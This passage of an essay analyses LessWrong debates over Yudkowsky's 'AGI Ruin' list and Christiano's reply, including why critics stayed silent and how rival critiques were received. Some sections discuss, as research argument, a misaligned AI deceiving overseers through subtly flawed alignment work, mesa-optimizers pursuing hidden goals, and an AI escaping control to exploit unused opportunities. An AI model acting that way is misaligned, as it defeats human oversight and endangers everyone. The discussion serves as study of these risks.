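Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, objected that experts can have correct intuitions that they cannot yet put into words. He said people who don't trust an expert are entitled to ask for an explanation, but the expert's own confidence should depend on whether the intuitions are correct, not on how easily the expert can persuade others.

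Ngo accepted that this was a judgement call and that he had no fixed rule for how far an expert's intuitions could go beyond their explanations. He listed several things he looked for and thought Yudkowsky did not do particularly well on any of them. The last was predicting events in advance instead of explaining them afterwards. Ngo had pressed him to do this in their debate, and Yudkowsky had seemed confused that he cared about the difference, which made Ngo trust his intuitions less. Ngo allowed that Yudkowsky might have detailed ideas about how intelligence works that he was unwilling to publish, but said it was then up to Yudkowsky to tell people he had them, so that they could take that into account.

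Christiano agreed with Davis that intuition could justify high confidence in something a person could not explain clearly. But he thought such intuitions usually, and perhaps always, had to be grounded in predictions, including the many unspoken ones people make whenever they get something done. For example, an engineer who cannot explain why a design will work can test that intuition by building it.

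Davis's point weakens Ngo's inference, because a person can be right but bad at explaining why. But it gives readers no reason to share Yudkowsky's confidence, since they have no access to his intuitions. It is also a weaker objection to Christiano's version of the complaint, because Christiano would have accepted successful predictions in place of an explanation.

### Researchers who agreed, and where they did not

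Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, agreed with almost all of the reply. He meant that he would have actively agreed with the claims if someone had shown them to him without saying where they came from. He was trying to separate his opinion of the claims from his opinion of their author, but he had read them under Christiano's name and had no way to test whether he had succeeded.

Shah then listed the claims that did not meet his standard. He found the claims about how Yudkowsky thinks plausible but could not vouch for them, because he had engaged with Yudkowsky much less than Christiano had. He also had reservations about some of Christiano's points of agreement with Yudkowsky. Shah accepted that, in general, an AI learns about the world more reliably than it learns to be nice, but he wanted to know more about the system and its training before applying this to a particular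 case, and expected to remain unsure even then. He saw nothing wrong with researchers concentrating on cases where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. On these points, Christiano was closer to Yudkowsky than Shah was.

Shah's comments also led Christiano to retract part of disagreement 22, the claim that early AI systems would make human work on alignment obsolete. Christiano conceded that people would probably still have something to add while AI systems were worse than them in many ways. He kept the weaker claim that such systems might contribute a great deal compared with humans. That is enough for most of his argument, since he only needed AI to help with alignment, not take over the work.

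Jan Kulveit broadly sided with Christiano where he and Yudkowsky disagreed, but differed somewhat from both on some points. He agreed with them that the world might respond to AI in a totally unproductive way, but he also saw a decent chance of a somewhat productive response, and thought this was one of the main areas where people could make a difference. He pointed to the early months of COVID-19, when he thought governments had ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He also drew on some inside experience of how governments make decisions. One reader doubted that Taiwan was typical. Another offered Australia as an example, citing 0.37 COVID-19 deaths per thousand people there, against 3.0 in the United States.

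The example supports Kulveit's limited claim that governments vary. It offers less encouragement about AI, because a country that controls an infection badly suffers most of the harm itself, whereas Yudkowsky argues that one careless developer anywhere is enough to kill everyone.

Christiano replied that he and Kulveit broadly agreed about this. They also discussed how AI would affect existing conflicts between states. Christiano agreed that this was important for policy and could reduce humanity's ability to cope with other problems during the transition. But he thought it was somewhat less important than alignment and expected it to get much more attention without help from alignment researchers.

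When *AGI Ruin* appeared, Sam Marks wrote his own list of disagreements but kept it to himself. He later compared it with Christiano's and was pleased to find a lot of overlap. Because he had written his first, he could not have taken the objections from Christiano or been swayed by Christiano's reputation. The overlap is therefore better evidence than later praise that the objections occurred naturally to informed readers. It is weaker evidence that they are correct, since two people in the same field may have absorbed the same arguments.

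### An argument from human values

Marks's comment started a long discussion, part of which went further than the reply. Yudkowsky had said in the list that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about particular things in the outside world rather than its own inputs or rewards. One participant answered that the human genome does this millions of times a day, because children grow up to care about people, dogs and tasty food, and that no parent seriously wonders whether a child will care about door hinges instead. The participant thought people should look at how human values form before deciding that the problem was so hard, because humans are the only general intelligences anyone has observed.

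Another participant agreed that people end up caring about fairly predictable things outside themselves, but pointed out that no one chose those things in advance and then produced a mind that cared about them. Developers of a powerful AI would need to do that. This objection seems right. The human case shows that a learning process can produce stable concern for real objects, which makes one of Yudkowsky's obstacles look less fundamental, but it provides no method for choosing those objects.

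### Is it easier to check work than to produce it?

Disagreement 19, Christiano's claim that checking work is much easier than producing it, met some of the most direct resistance. One reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields, and for any counterexamples. Christiano named several fields and said he believed the claim held essentially all the time, but that he had worked in only a few fields.

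The most serious objection came from a commenter who argued that, in many fields, most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. A person who lacks this knowledge will have as much trouble judging an expert as doing the expert's work. The commenter added that clear counterexamples would be rare, because the fields where checking is hardest are also the hardest for outsiders to understand. This makes the claim hard to test, since the easiest examples to collect will favour Christiano.

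Another commenter cited Alfred Kempe's proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. Subtle flaws are even more likely when the author is trying to deceive the reader, as a misaligned AI might be. Someone else cited Marx and Freud as thinkers whom academics had taken very seriously but whose theories the commenter considered worthless.

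Kempe's case weakens Christiano's general claim less than it seems to. Finding the mistake took eleven years, but finding a correct proof took much longer, so checking was still easier. The general claim can hold despite many such cases. His use of it is easier to challenge, because people relying on an AI's alignment research would need to catch the important errors before acting on it. The objection about expertise is also especially strong for alignment, because it is a young field whose researchers disagree about which questions matter.

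### Other objections to the reply

Several commenters defended versions of Yudkowsky's arguments that Christiano had not fully answered. One proposed a position between the two men's on the "first critical try", arguing that even if researchers learned everything experiments could teach them and handled the politics as well as possible, they might avoid only the embarrassing failures. An unforeseen failure could still occur once AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and it would be irrecoverable. How much this matters depends on how often unforeseen failures occur, which the commenter thought was the real disagreement.

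Another commenter stressed that researchers have to work by analogy. They can study weak AIs that would lose a fight with humanity, but the lessons might not apply to one that would win, because it may differ in important ways. Neither Christiano nor his critic could show how closely the small models of alignment failure that researchers already study resemble the dangerous case.

The same person questioned a premise that Christiano had barely defended, that AI would speed up alignment research as much as research on AI itself. Developers know how to train an AI on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as improving the score of another program. They know much less about how to direct it at alignment, where no such measure exists. Another reader said that many of the other disagreements depended on how useful AI would be before it became catastrophically dangerous. If Yudkowsky was right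 about that, this reader thought, his views on nanotechnology, advanced deception and the slow pace of alignment research became much more plausible.

Christiano's idea that aligned AI systems would use up "free energy", the opportunities an unaligned AI could exploit, also drew a detailed objection. People might not trust even an aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons, hack into an enemy's or improve itself without limit. Using up the free energy might also require breaking laws or getting an implausibly large number of people to agree. For example, the only defence against self-replicating machines might be other machines that spread through the wild and across national borders, and people might refuse to release them. These limits wouldn't stop an unaligned AI, so some free energy would remain. Christiano had himself argued that states would see an AI company with overwhelming power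 as a threat. The more they restrain the owners of aligned systems, the more opportunities they leave for an AI that escapes control.

Other commenters disagreed about which kind of AI to expect. One thought that large language models were probably safe but limited, and that the real danger would come from a more brain-like design that builds a model of the world and learns by trial and reward. In that case, years of practice on language models might teach researchers little about the dangerous system. Someone replied that people would turn language models into systems that reason and act by improving "chain of thought" methods, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. If so, gradual practice would be more useful, as Christiano expected.

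One commenter described their own view as roughly what Christiano would think if he expected AI much sooner. Christiano put the chance of a "singularity", meaning a complete transformation of the world by AI, at about 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. The commenter took this to imply a future in which people would still be in control in 2035, with governments already alert to the danger after several minor disasters, and thirteen more years of alignment research to draw on. They gave that world a better than even chance of surviving, but did not expect it to come about. They argued that if Christiano put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 50 per cent, he should expect faster change, less capable governments and fewer useful warnings. He could keep most of his listed disagreements, they thought, but would have to raise his overall estimate of the risk.

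Another reader had thought Christiano expected transformative AI within years, and was puzzled by his dates. Christiano explained that the years he meant would start only once AI was having a large effect, such as adding 10 per cent to the economy. They would end when the economy was doubling every year or two, or when something equally drastic was happening. He thought AI's impact in 2022 was still very small by that standard.

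Readers also pressed Christiano on two of his replies to Yudkowsky's claims about the field. One reader had skimmed the ELK report and could not find the ten difficulties that Christiano said it described. Christiano pointed to the long footnote in his reply and explained that the report had no single list because it was organised around possible solutions and the problems with each. The report did contain the difficulties, but comparing them with Yudkowsky's took some work.

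Another commenter asked what Christiano's plan was, since he denied that surviving worlds would have one in Yudkowsky's sense. Christiano answered that most worlds would have no such plan, whether or not they survived. The best would have many good plans and extensive analysis of how each might go. He would give such a world very low odds of doom even if alignment was impossible in principle, presumably because its people would find out in time and not build the machine. Ngo thought the argument was partly about how much detail something needs before it counts as a plan. "Keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved" is a sort of plan, and whether it has a gap depends on how hard one thinks the problem is.

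### Yudkowsky's response

When a commenter called the reply a solid contribution, Yudkowsky wrote, "Agreed explicitly for the record." This was generous, since Christiano had called his reasoning sloppy and his confidence wild in the post. It may also have reassured Yudkowsky's admirers who were unsure whether to upvote the reply. However, he did not say which of the 27 disagreements he accepted, if any.

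Christiano had understood Yudkowsky to doubt that developers could build a powerful system by training it to imitate human thoughts, but Shah read the passage in the list as saying that such training would not make the system safe. Yudkowsky also replied on this point and confirmed Shah's reading. He said developers could certainly get a powerful system that way, but in the limit they would get a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network with its own goal, which works out how to imitate people as a means to that goal.

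Christiano replied that the important question was when imitation would produce a misaligned optimizer. If it gave developers superhuman help first, they could use that help. He thought existing language models solved problems because they were imitating people who solve problems. It was much easier to get useful work out of them that way than to set up a situation where they had to solve a hard problem to predict what a person would do. Each stronger model that still worked like this would be weak evidence that a misaligned optimizer would come later than Yudkowsky thought. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to predict when it would come, so that evidence could count for or against Yudkowsky's view.

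Christiano had made the same request in his reply, and Yudkowsky's short answer on imitation did not meet it. The answer also did not address the political objections to pivotal acts, the claim that AI could help with alignment before it became dangerous, or the charge that Yudkowsky's conclusions were stronger than his arguments. In the discussion under Marks's comment, Yudkowsky was more interested in why somebody with a list of disagreements had not published it.

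## Why had other critics kept their disagreements to themselves?

When Marks mentioned his unpublished list, Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had taken the field's silence as a sign that nobody else could write a document like his. Now he suggested that people might worry about how others would receive their disagreement "until Paul does". He said this was common in many fields, and he thought it explained why the tone of discussion about AI safety had changed so quickly once he had said outright that everybody was dead. If critics were holding back for the same reason, he wanted them to start talking, especially any who thought they had solutions.

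### Marks's answer

Marks was a graduate student in mathematics moving into a career in alignment. He took the question literally and tried to give his true reasons in order of importance, including any that made him look bad. His main reason was that he had written the list for himself and decided that turning it into a proper post wasn't worth the effort.

His lack of name recognition also held him back. He feared that readers would treat his opinions as the ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer, and he was especially protective of his reputation while he was changing careers. He did not blame readers for being wary, because LessWrong did have a fair number of posts by people with a shallow grasp of alignment. A very public argument was likely to attract more of them, he said, which made him more reluctant to join this one.

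Marks had also expected somebody more established to publish a better rebuttal than his, and he was right. His fourth reason was a general anxiety that his ideas might be dumb or that nobody would take them seriously. His fifth was that he was angry, and he worried that a reply would sound angrier than he would want on reflection, which could damage his reputation. He thought the list was somewhere between unhelpful and harmful, and the morning after it appeared he told a friend he wished he had a mood ring with a colour for "mad at Eliezer Yudkowsky".

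He added one more reason, mainly because it made a funny story, and said it accounted for about 1 per cent of his hesitation. He was going to teach a course at Harvard on the kind of decision theory MIRI studies, and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. He doubted that Yudkowsky would accept an invitation from someone who had written an angry list.

Only that reason depended on how Yudkowsky himself might react. Marks's other reasons were that he worried about what readers in general would think of him and that he had decided the job was too much work. His answer to Yudkowsky's question was therefore a partial yes. He feared a bad reception, but the effort deterred him more, so a friendlier forum might not have been enough to make him publish.

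The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was better known than Marks, also doubted that a response was worth the time. He published *On AGI Ruin* on 13 June, six days before Christiano's reply. He explained that he did not work in AI safety and lacked technical knowledge of it, so he had not planned to respond. He thought he might waste everyone's time and make stupid errors. Anonymous sponsors then paid him to write the post, which also persuaded him that people would find it valuable, whereas Marks had no such evidence that anyone wanted his list.

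### Condescension from a community leader

The commenter concernedcitizen64 put more of the blame on Yudkowsky, who they thought had a blind spot about his position as a community leader. In their view, when a very well-respected person writes a long, angry post telling others that they cannot do original work and that their efforts are a distraction, those people stop proposing plans because they do not want to add to the "noise" or look stupid. The commenter thought that most readers, perhaps all but a few regulars such as Christiano, would conclude that they should keep quiet even if they believed they had a solution.

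Yudkowsky found this hard to reconcile with Marks's behaviour. He argued that someone who thought they were incapable of judging the question would be unlikely to write a list of objections to him. He worried that someone who wrote one and did not publish it expected "social pushback that isn't just from me". Another user, swarriner, replied that this is what happens when a leader makes it normal to condescend to people who ask questions.

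Swarriner wanted to discuss alignment as a layperson, but said they would never post their questions and criticisms on LessWrong. They cited an April 2022 answer that Yudkowsky began with "As a minor token of how much you're missing". Even if Yudkowsky did not respond to them that way, they expected that someone who had learned from his example would. They thought the forum had become noticeably more hostile since "Death with Dignity", and held him partly responsible.

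These comments explain how Yudkowsky could discourage people he never answered. But the state of mind he called inconsistent is ordinary. Marks had written his list for himself. People often write down objections to find out whether they believe them, and may still doubt the result is good enough to show anyone.

Some of the best evidence of intimidation comes from Aryeh Englander. On 7 June, two days after the list appeared, he opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* (2022) because he had been reluctant to ask questions about the list. He wrote that he disliked conflict, was intimidated by strong personalities, and did not want Yudkowsky or anyone else to yell at him. He also didn't want to look uninformed, and he felt that people would expect him to do a lot of research first. Christiano had not yet replied, and Yudkowsky had not yet asked anyone to explain their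 silence, so neither event can have shaped his account.

Englander designed the thread to remove these obstacles. He told people they didn't have to look for an answer before asking, barred insulting replies, and encouraged readers to submit questions they had heard elsewhere, so that nobody could tell whether a question was the asker's own. He also asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question, and had considered banning such downvotes, evidently because he expected low scores to discourage people as harsh replies did. But his own difficulty was with asking questions, and someone who is afraid to ask a basic question may not yet have a criticism to publish.

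One commenter was not put off by Yudkowsky's manner, and said his bluntness was why they would go to him first with a plan for reducing the danger from AI. Because he was obviously not trying to seem professional or impressive, they found it easier to tell what he cared about, and trusted him to recognise a good idea even if it came from a nobody.

### Do critics of Yudkowsky face a higher standard?

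One prominent user agreed with concernedcitizen64 about the effect on readers but thought people should resist it. When the user noticed themselves worrying about status, they tried to treat Yudkowsky as a source of claims, some of them interesting and true, and to judge each one for themselves, including any claim that everyone's ideas were awful.

Dirichlet-to-Neumann, another user, objected that people do care about social pressure, and that anyone who wants to succeed has to take this into account. They claimed that on LessWrong, people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard than people who agreed with him, or others would gang up to explain how wrong they were. They thought the same applied, to some degree, to critics of any famous user, including the user they were answering. Critics therefore filtered what they said more heavily.

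The prominent user conceded most of this. They agreed that the incentives around disagreeing with Yudkowsky were bad, which they blamed on his condescension and rudeness and on other failures on the forum. Their advice was meant to help readers think independently, and they agreed that it did not fix the forum.

Dirichlet-to-Neumann gave no examples of criticisms that would have been received better if they had supported Yudkowsky. Testing the claim would require comparing posts of similar quality on each side, which is difficult when voters disagree about what counts as quality. Christiano's success does not refute the claim, because an experienced researcher's post could succeed even if critics were held to a very high standard.

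Another user, owngrove, guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of disagreeing with a high-status person. They suggested that many people see themselves as learning about alignment and don't yet expect to contribute. Such people write down their thoughts to understand the subject better or to check them against later events. They don't want to dilute the discussion, and they worry that a poor first impression will stick. Owngrove, a self-described chronic lurker, admitted that many of their own reasons for lurking were "pretty dumb". They granted that Yudkowsky's remarks about the field could lower people's confidence in their ideas, but thought LessWrong was good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism.

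The reassurance that good criticism is welcome would have given little comfort to people who doubted the quality of their own. In a similar argument among effective altruists about their movement, *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* attributes most good-faith fears about speaking up to imposter syndrome, a capable person's feeling that they are a fraud, but accepts that some criticisms may indirectly harm the critic socially. Newcomers often cannot tell whether their fear is exaggerated until they have published.

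Several people suggested remedies. One summarised advice from a book on avoiding disasters, which says that leaders rarely get enough criticism just by encouraging subordinates to speak. They also need to seem approachable, admit mistakes, arrange regular conversations and accept that some of the criticism will be poor. By this standard, Yudkowsky's call for people to start talking was unlikely to achieve much alone. Another commenter pointed out that the Alignment Forum already filtered for quality, so LessWrong could be more tolerant. Somebody proposed a place for bad solutions, like the one for dumb questions, and Englander opened a thread for half-baked AI safety ideas on 23 June, four days after Christiano's reply.

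### Critics who did not expect to get through

David Johnston had already published a few alignment posts on LessWrong, which he called half-baked, and readers had mostly ignored them. He decided that in future he would either develop his ideas fully, look for somewhere else to publish, or not bother, and he was not enthusiastic about the first option. His posts may have deserved little attention, but an author who gets no response cannot easily tell whether the argument was weak or nobody read it.

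Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had a different difficulty. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about how minds come to have values, but neither had yet explained the alternative in a way that most readers understood. Pope said he could point out many errors in the list, but he did not expect this to be particularly useful. He thought, for instance, that human values are less fragile than they seem, and that an AI whose values partly overlapped with people's might leave humanity in a tolerable state. Readers could not judge these claims without the theory behind them, so he planned to write about the deeper disagreement first.

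Turner was working on that theory, which he called shard theory. It holds that a person gradually forms values as rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to those rewards. He had a document about it but had not turned it into a public post because he feared "idea inoculation", in which people who encounter a poor version of an idea become resistant to a better one. He guessed that the document had made sense to perhaps ten people. Most readers misunderstood something early on and gave up because it looked like one more speculative theory. Still, he thought people urgently needed to evaluate the theory because time was running out.

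Pope and Turner held back because they expected readers to misunderstand them and thought a failed first attempt would make the next one harder. Neither mentioned being afraid of Yudkowsky. Christiano could avoid much of the risk of being misunderstood because many of his objections used ideas that LessWrong's readers already knew. Pope later published long objections to Yudkowsky's case, which suggests that he had delayed his criticism rather than abandoned it.

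### Fear, neglect and deference

Any critic has to decide whether a post is worth the effort. Fear of punishment adds to the cost of writing it. A critic who expects readers to ignore the post sees less benefit, and so does one who expects somebody better placed to make the same points. These explanations predict different things:

| Reason for silence | Who is most likely to stay silent | What happens when little-known critics publish | What happens after a respected critic speaks |
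|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | People with a career or reputation to protect | They get hostile replies and downvotes | More people publish, because dissent seems safer |
| Expecting to be ignored | People without a following | They get few votes or comments of any kind | Unknown authors still struggle to find readers |
| Leaving it to someone better placed | Anyone who expects a stronger critic to reply | They get a fair hearing if they have something to add | Fewer people publish, because someone has done the job |

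Marks described elements of all three explanations. He felt able to share his disagreements after Christiano's reply, which fits the fear explanation. But he did so in a comment comparing his list with Christiano's, which was much less work than writing a full rebuttal. He also said he would not be surprised if some readers had spent the past week drafting rebuttals and were now wondering whether to post them. If they gave up, Christiano's reply prevented some criticism from being published, although it also made criticism safer.

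Alex Lawsen's *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (2022) shows that a respected critic's reply did not make all other responses redundant. Lawsen, who was not an alignment researcher, published his reactions in August with little editing, roughly as he would write tweets, and referred readers to Christiano for expert views. He had tried to record what he thought before adjusting for opinion in the field, and hoped mainly to encourage others to do the same. The post drew no comments, as someone who expected to be ignored would have predicted, but quick notes published ten weeks after the list are a weak test of that expectation.

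Fear seems to have mattered most to people who wanted to ask questions or join in as laypeople, such as Englander and swarriner. Marks, Johnston, Pope and Turner, who already had their own ideas about alignment, gave more weight to effort, neglect or the difficulty of explaining themselves. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the people in the exchange chose to speak. The most frightened critics would probably not have explained their fear to Yudkowsky in public, especially under their own names. But he had asked specifically about social pressure, which gave people with a grievance against him a reason to answer. The answers of about a dozen volunteers can't show how common each reason was.

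### The criticisms that nobody can count

Unpublished criticisms have no karma, so comparing the reply's karma with that of other criticisms leaves them out. The result then depends on who decided to publish.

Suppose Dirichlet-to-Neumann was right and little-known critics published only when they had an unusually strong case. As an invented example, twenty of them might have drafted posts that would have averaged 40 points, while the five who published averaged 100. Comparing Christiano with those five would make it look easier for an unknown critic to win votes than it was.

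Comparing Christiano's reply with other critics' posts could also exaggerate the advantage of his name. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a former grant-maker argues that the people who could best criticize effective altruism's leaders generally stay quiet, while the loudest critics tend to have less to lose and less to offer. If that was also true of Yudkowsky's critics, the published posts were worse than the unpublished criticism, and their quality would explain some of the gap in reception between them and Christiano's reply.

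Critics who shared Christiano's objections had the most reason to defer to him, while those with unusual theories still had to explain them. The other published criticisms may therefore be harder to follow than his, and a low score could reflect unfamiliar ideas more than unclear writing.

The other critics' silence may also have raised the reply's score. LessWrong does not show who voted for a post, so people who were afraid to publish their objections, or had not found the time, could still upvote Christiano's without risk. If ten critics had each published a rebuttal, their supporters might have divided their attention among all ten. Instead, many of those supporters found their objections in one post by an author they already trusted.

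## How were similar criticisms by other authors received?

In May 2022, before Christiano's reply, a pseudonymous forecaster accused Yudkowsky of boasting about predictions he had never properly made. Only one LessWrong post scored higher that month. Other critics, some of them well known in the field, received between a few dozen and nearly 400 points. None came close to the roughly 900 points that Christiano's reply received.

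### Choosing the cases

A fair comparison has to include criticisms that failed, which are harder to find because rankings put them last. June 2022 is the best month to search because the list and the reply both appeared then, and LessWrong's hundred highest-scoring posts from that month include some with only about 43 points. The titles include several answers to Yudkowsky by people with no reputation in alignment. The top fifty or so posts of the whole year add more cases, but only successful ones. Two posts from late June that scored too low for the monthly hundred help balance them.

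The cases all dispute Yudkowsky's argument, his record or his remedies, or respond directly to the list. A search by title misses criticisms with uninformative titles and all those written as comments, so it probably still over-represents posts that did well.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum a few hours before Christiano published his reply. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had already criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in a set of slides and a podcast interview. This post was mostly about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. Garfinkel argued that they should give it no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

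Garfinkel's evidence was a series of claims he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team in a basement whose AI would learn to rewrite itself and soon take over the world. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought the past decade had counted against this scenario, because progress had depended on huge amounts of data and computing power.

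Garfinkel called his other examples more disputable. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps. Yudkowsky later relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI behaviour from a theorem about rational choice. Other researchers have since argued that these show little or nothing about real systems. Garfinkel also complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

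Garfinkel was very calm. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He admitted that he had not read some of the documents properly, and estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something. He also said that AI risk deserved extremely serious attention, but worried that exaggerated estimates could distort priorities, make people anxious and give the community a reputation for being irrational or cultish.

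The post had 285 points in a 2025 count, the fourth-highest total on the Effective Altruism Forum for June 2022. Despite its calm tone, it led to a heated dispute, with 194 comments. That is about 1.5 points per comment, close to the figure for Yudkowsky's list and well below the 4 for Christiano's reply.

One alignment researcher agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but downvoted the post because its claims were much too strong and its method was bad. They argued that anyone who does pioneering work will get some things wrong, and that people who had never made a large claim would look better when judged by their track records, even if they had contributed less. The researcher would have advised people to defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for his overconfidence. Another commenter pointed out that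 in 2001 Yudkowsky had called his timetable "only a guess", and that he had long since disowned what he wrote in that period.

The same researcher told people to read Christiano's reply instead, because it set out specific agreements and disagreements. They thought the agreements were a tribute to Yudkowsky's record. Garfinkel also recommended the reply and thought it more useful overall than his own post. He defended discussing both because non-experts form their views partly from arguments and partly from trusting others.

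Few readers directly compared the two posts. This one said they preferred Christiano's for its content, though his standing may also have influenced them. But Christiano also cited failed predictions and accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence, so criticising Yudkowsky's record was not enough by itself to turn readers against a post. Readers who disliked those passages could still consider his many arguments about AI, whereas Garfinkel's post had little else to offer readers who rejected its method.

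### Garfinkel's list of his own mistakes

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a long comment about what he had got right and wrong. He thought his arguments did not adequately support his central claim. He had given some evidence against Yudkowsky's reliability, but had hardly tried to weigh it against the reasons for deferring to him, such as the years Yudkowsky had spent on the problem. Garfinkel said he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post as just some evidence about Yudkowsky's estimates.

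He also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He wrote the post using the first examples that came to mind, then realised that they could easily be a biased sample, so he dropped the claim that they were typical and added caveats. If he had rewritten the post, he would also have qualified his remarks about how suddenly AI might take off, and perhaps left out the coherence arguments.

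He stood by most of the rest, including the view that people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers. He rejected a comparison between Yudkowsky's early predictions and a silly high-school essay, because few people that age conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and spend years working to stop it.

Garfinkel also claimed that Yudkowsky's name had a large effect on readers. He said "Death with Dignity" had made a great impression without any substantial new arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much impact if someone else had written it. This seems right, but the post is an unusual case. It announced the attitude of MIRI's co-founder towards humanity's survival, which was news because of who he was. The impact of a numbered set of objections depends less on who wrote it.

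Garfinkel and Christiano were both established, and they published on the same day at almost the same length (17 and 18 minutes of reading, by the forums' estimates). But they published on different forums and criticized different targets. Criticism was also getting unusual attention on the Effective Altruism Forum that month. Its staff announced a contest for criticisms of effective altruism on 1 June, and two of the three posts that scored above Garfinkel's were critiques or were about critiques.

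Points on one forum also can't be converted into points on the other. Yudkowsky's list had 162 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 940 on LessWrong in a later 2025 count, a ratio of nearly six. At that ratio, Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's record, which had 285 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have about 1,650 on LessWrong, which is absurd. The list was a cross-post that most people had already read and voted on elsewhere, and a link to Christiano's reply similarly got only 130 points on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel's criticism scored higher than both there, mostly because it was the only one of the three originally posted on that forum.

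### A little-known critic who did well

A month earlier, on 20 May, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) had made a narrower and much ruder complaint. Jotto999 was an experienced user of Metaculus, a site that scores users' published numerical forecasts, but not a known alignment researcher. In April and May, Metaculus users had sharply brought forward their predicted date for a weak form of AGI. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for moving in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken years before.

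In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns that a recession may be coming, says that nobody can predict when, and takes credit for every fall in the market. The post argues that forecasters who want prestige have to record their predictions in advance, word them so clearly that people will agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had not done this on Metaculus, yet was sneering at people who had. Christiano made much the same complaint in his reply, calling Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess.

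The post had 331 points by May 2025. That was 22 more than Yudkowsky's post on AGI projects, published ten days later, and seven fewer than "Death with Dignity". This score is some evidence that LessWrong would tolerate a rude attack on its founder by an outsider.

The comments were more mixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said that Jotto999 had exaggerated by writing that Yudkowsky "claimed" to have a great record. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky seemed to be claiming better judgement about AI, which is different from a better record of scored forecasts. Jotto999 accepted that the wording was misleading and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also called Yudkowsky rude and obnoxious, and thought he should probably leave Twitter if he was going to behave like that. Zack Davis suggested a kinder reading of the tweets, in which Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about AI when a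 program beat a Go champion in 2016. But Davis found the sneering infuriating and said he had strongly upvoted the post.

Others thought Jotto999 was being unfair. One commenter thought the post showed bad faith and called one passage ten times more insulting than anything the post complained about. Another objected that almost nobody in the field expresses opinions as scored forecasts, so singling out Yudkowsky made him look more unusual than he was. People also looked for some kind of track record. One recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, while another found a registry listing two bets he had lost and none he had won.

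Yudkowsky defended himself in the comments. In April he had asked whether a forecast of where Metaculus would stand in three years might be saner than its current forecast. He said this implied that the forecast would move again within three years, and he claimed a successful prediction because it had moved by a similar amount within a month. Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only been asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the tweet. Another user pointed out that a five-year swing at some point within three years was very likely anyway. The forecast date did jump from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022, and it later came back to 2038.

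Tyre's comment has 83 points and Yudkowsky's has 35. Readers of this thread were evidently willing to upvote corrections of Yudkowsky, at least when he was defending a weak position.

Christiano wrote the highest-scoring comment, with 111 points. He thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson overall in their 2008 debate, particularly on how far AI would go and on whether general methods would beat specialised engineering. But he said that AI had since become a business of giant, expensive projects, and that nine people taking over the world with it looked, if anything, less likely than before. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed at the time and argued that teams of about ten people could still reach the frontier. Ten months later, someone pointed out that OpenAI credited nearly 300 people with GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as counterevidence.

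Jotto999's success shows that a critic could do well on LessWrong without seniority or good manners, though both may still have helped. Jotto999 had some relevant standing, since a practised forecaster can credibly complain about forecasting. The post took only six minutes to read, attacked behaviour that even some of Yudkowsky's friends found irritating, and did not require readers to judge any difficult claim about alignment. It also came before the list, when fewer people were following an argument about whether everyone would die.

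Garfinkel had written most of his post before he saw Jotto999's, and he acknowledged the overlap. The two authors differed in standing and tone but made related complaints, and each post ranked near the top of its forum for the month. This would be decent evidence that calmness and reputation do little to improve the reception of attacks on a person's record if the forums had been the same. Jotto999 also had the advantage of posting first.

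### Answers to the list on 13 June

Three people published relevant posts on LessWrong on 13 June, eight days after the list. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AGI Ruin* came first. It had an estimated reading time of 54 minutes, and had 165 points and 50 comments in the later 2025 count. That evening nsokolsky, a user not well known in alignment, asked in a 15-minute post whether an AGI could destroy humanity without trial and error. That post had 137 points and 72 comments.

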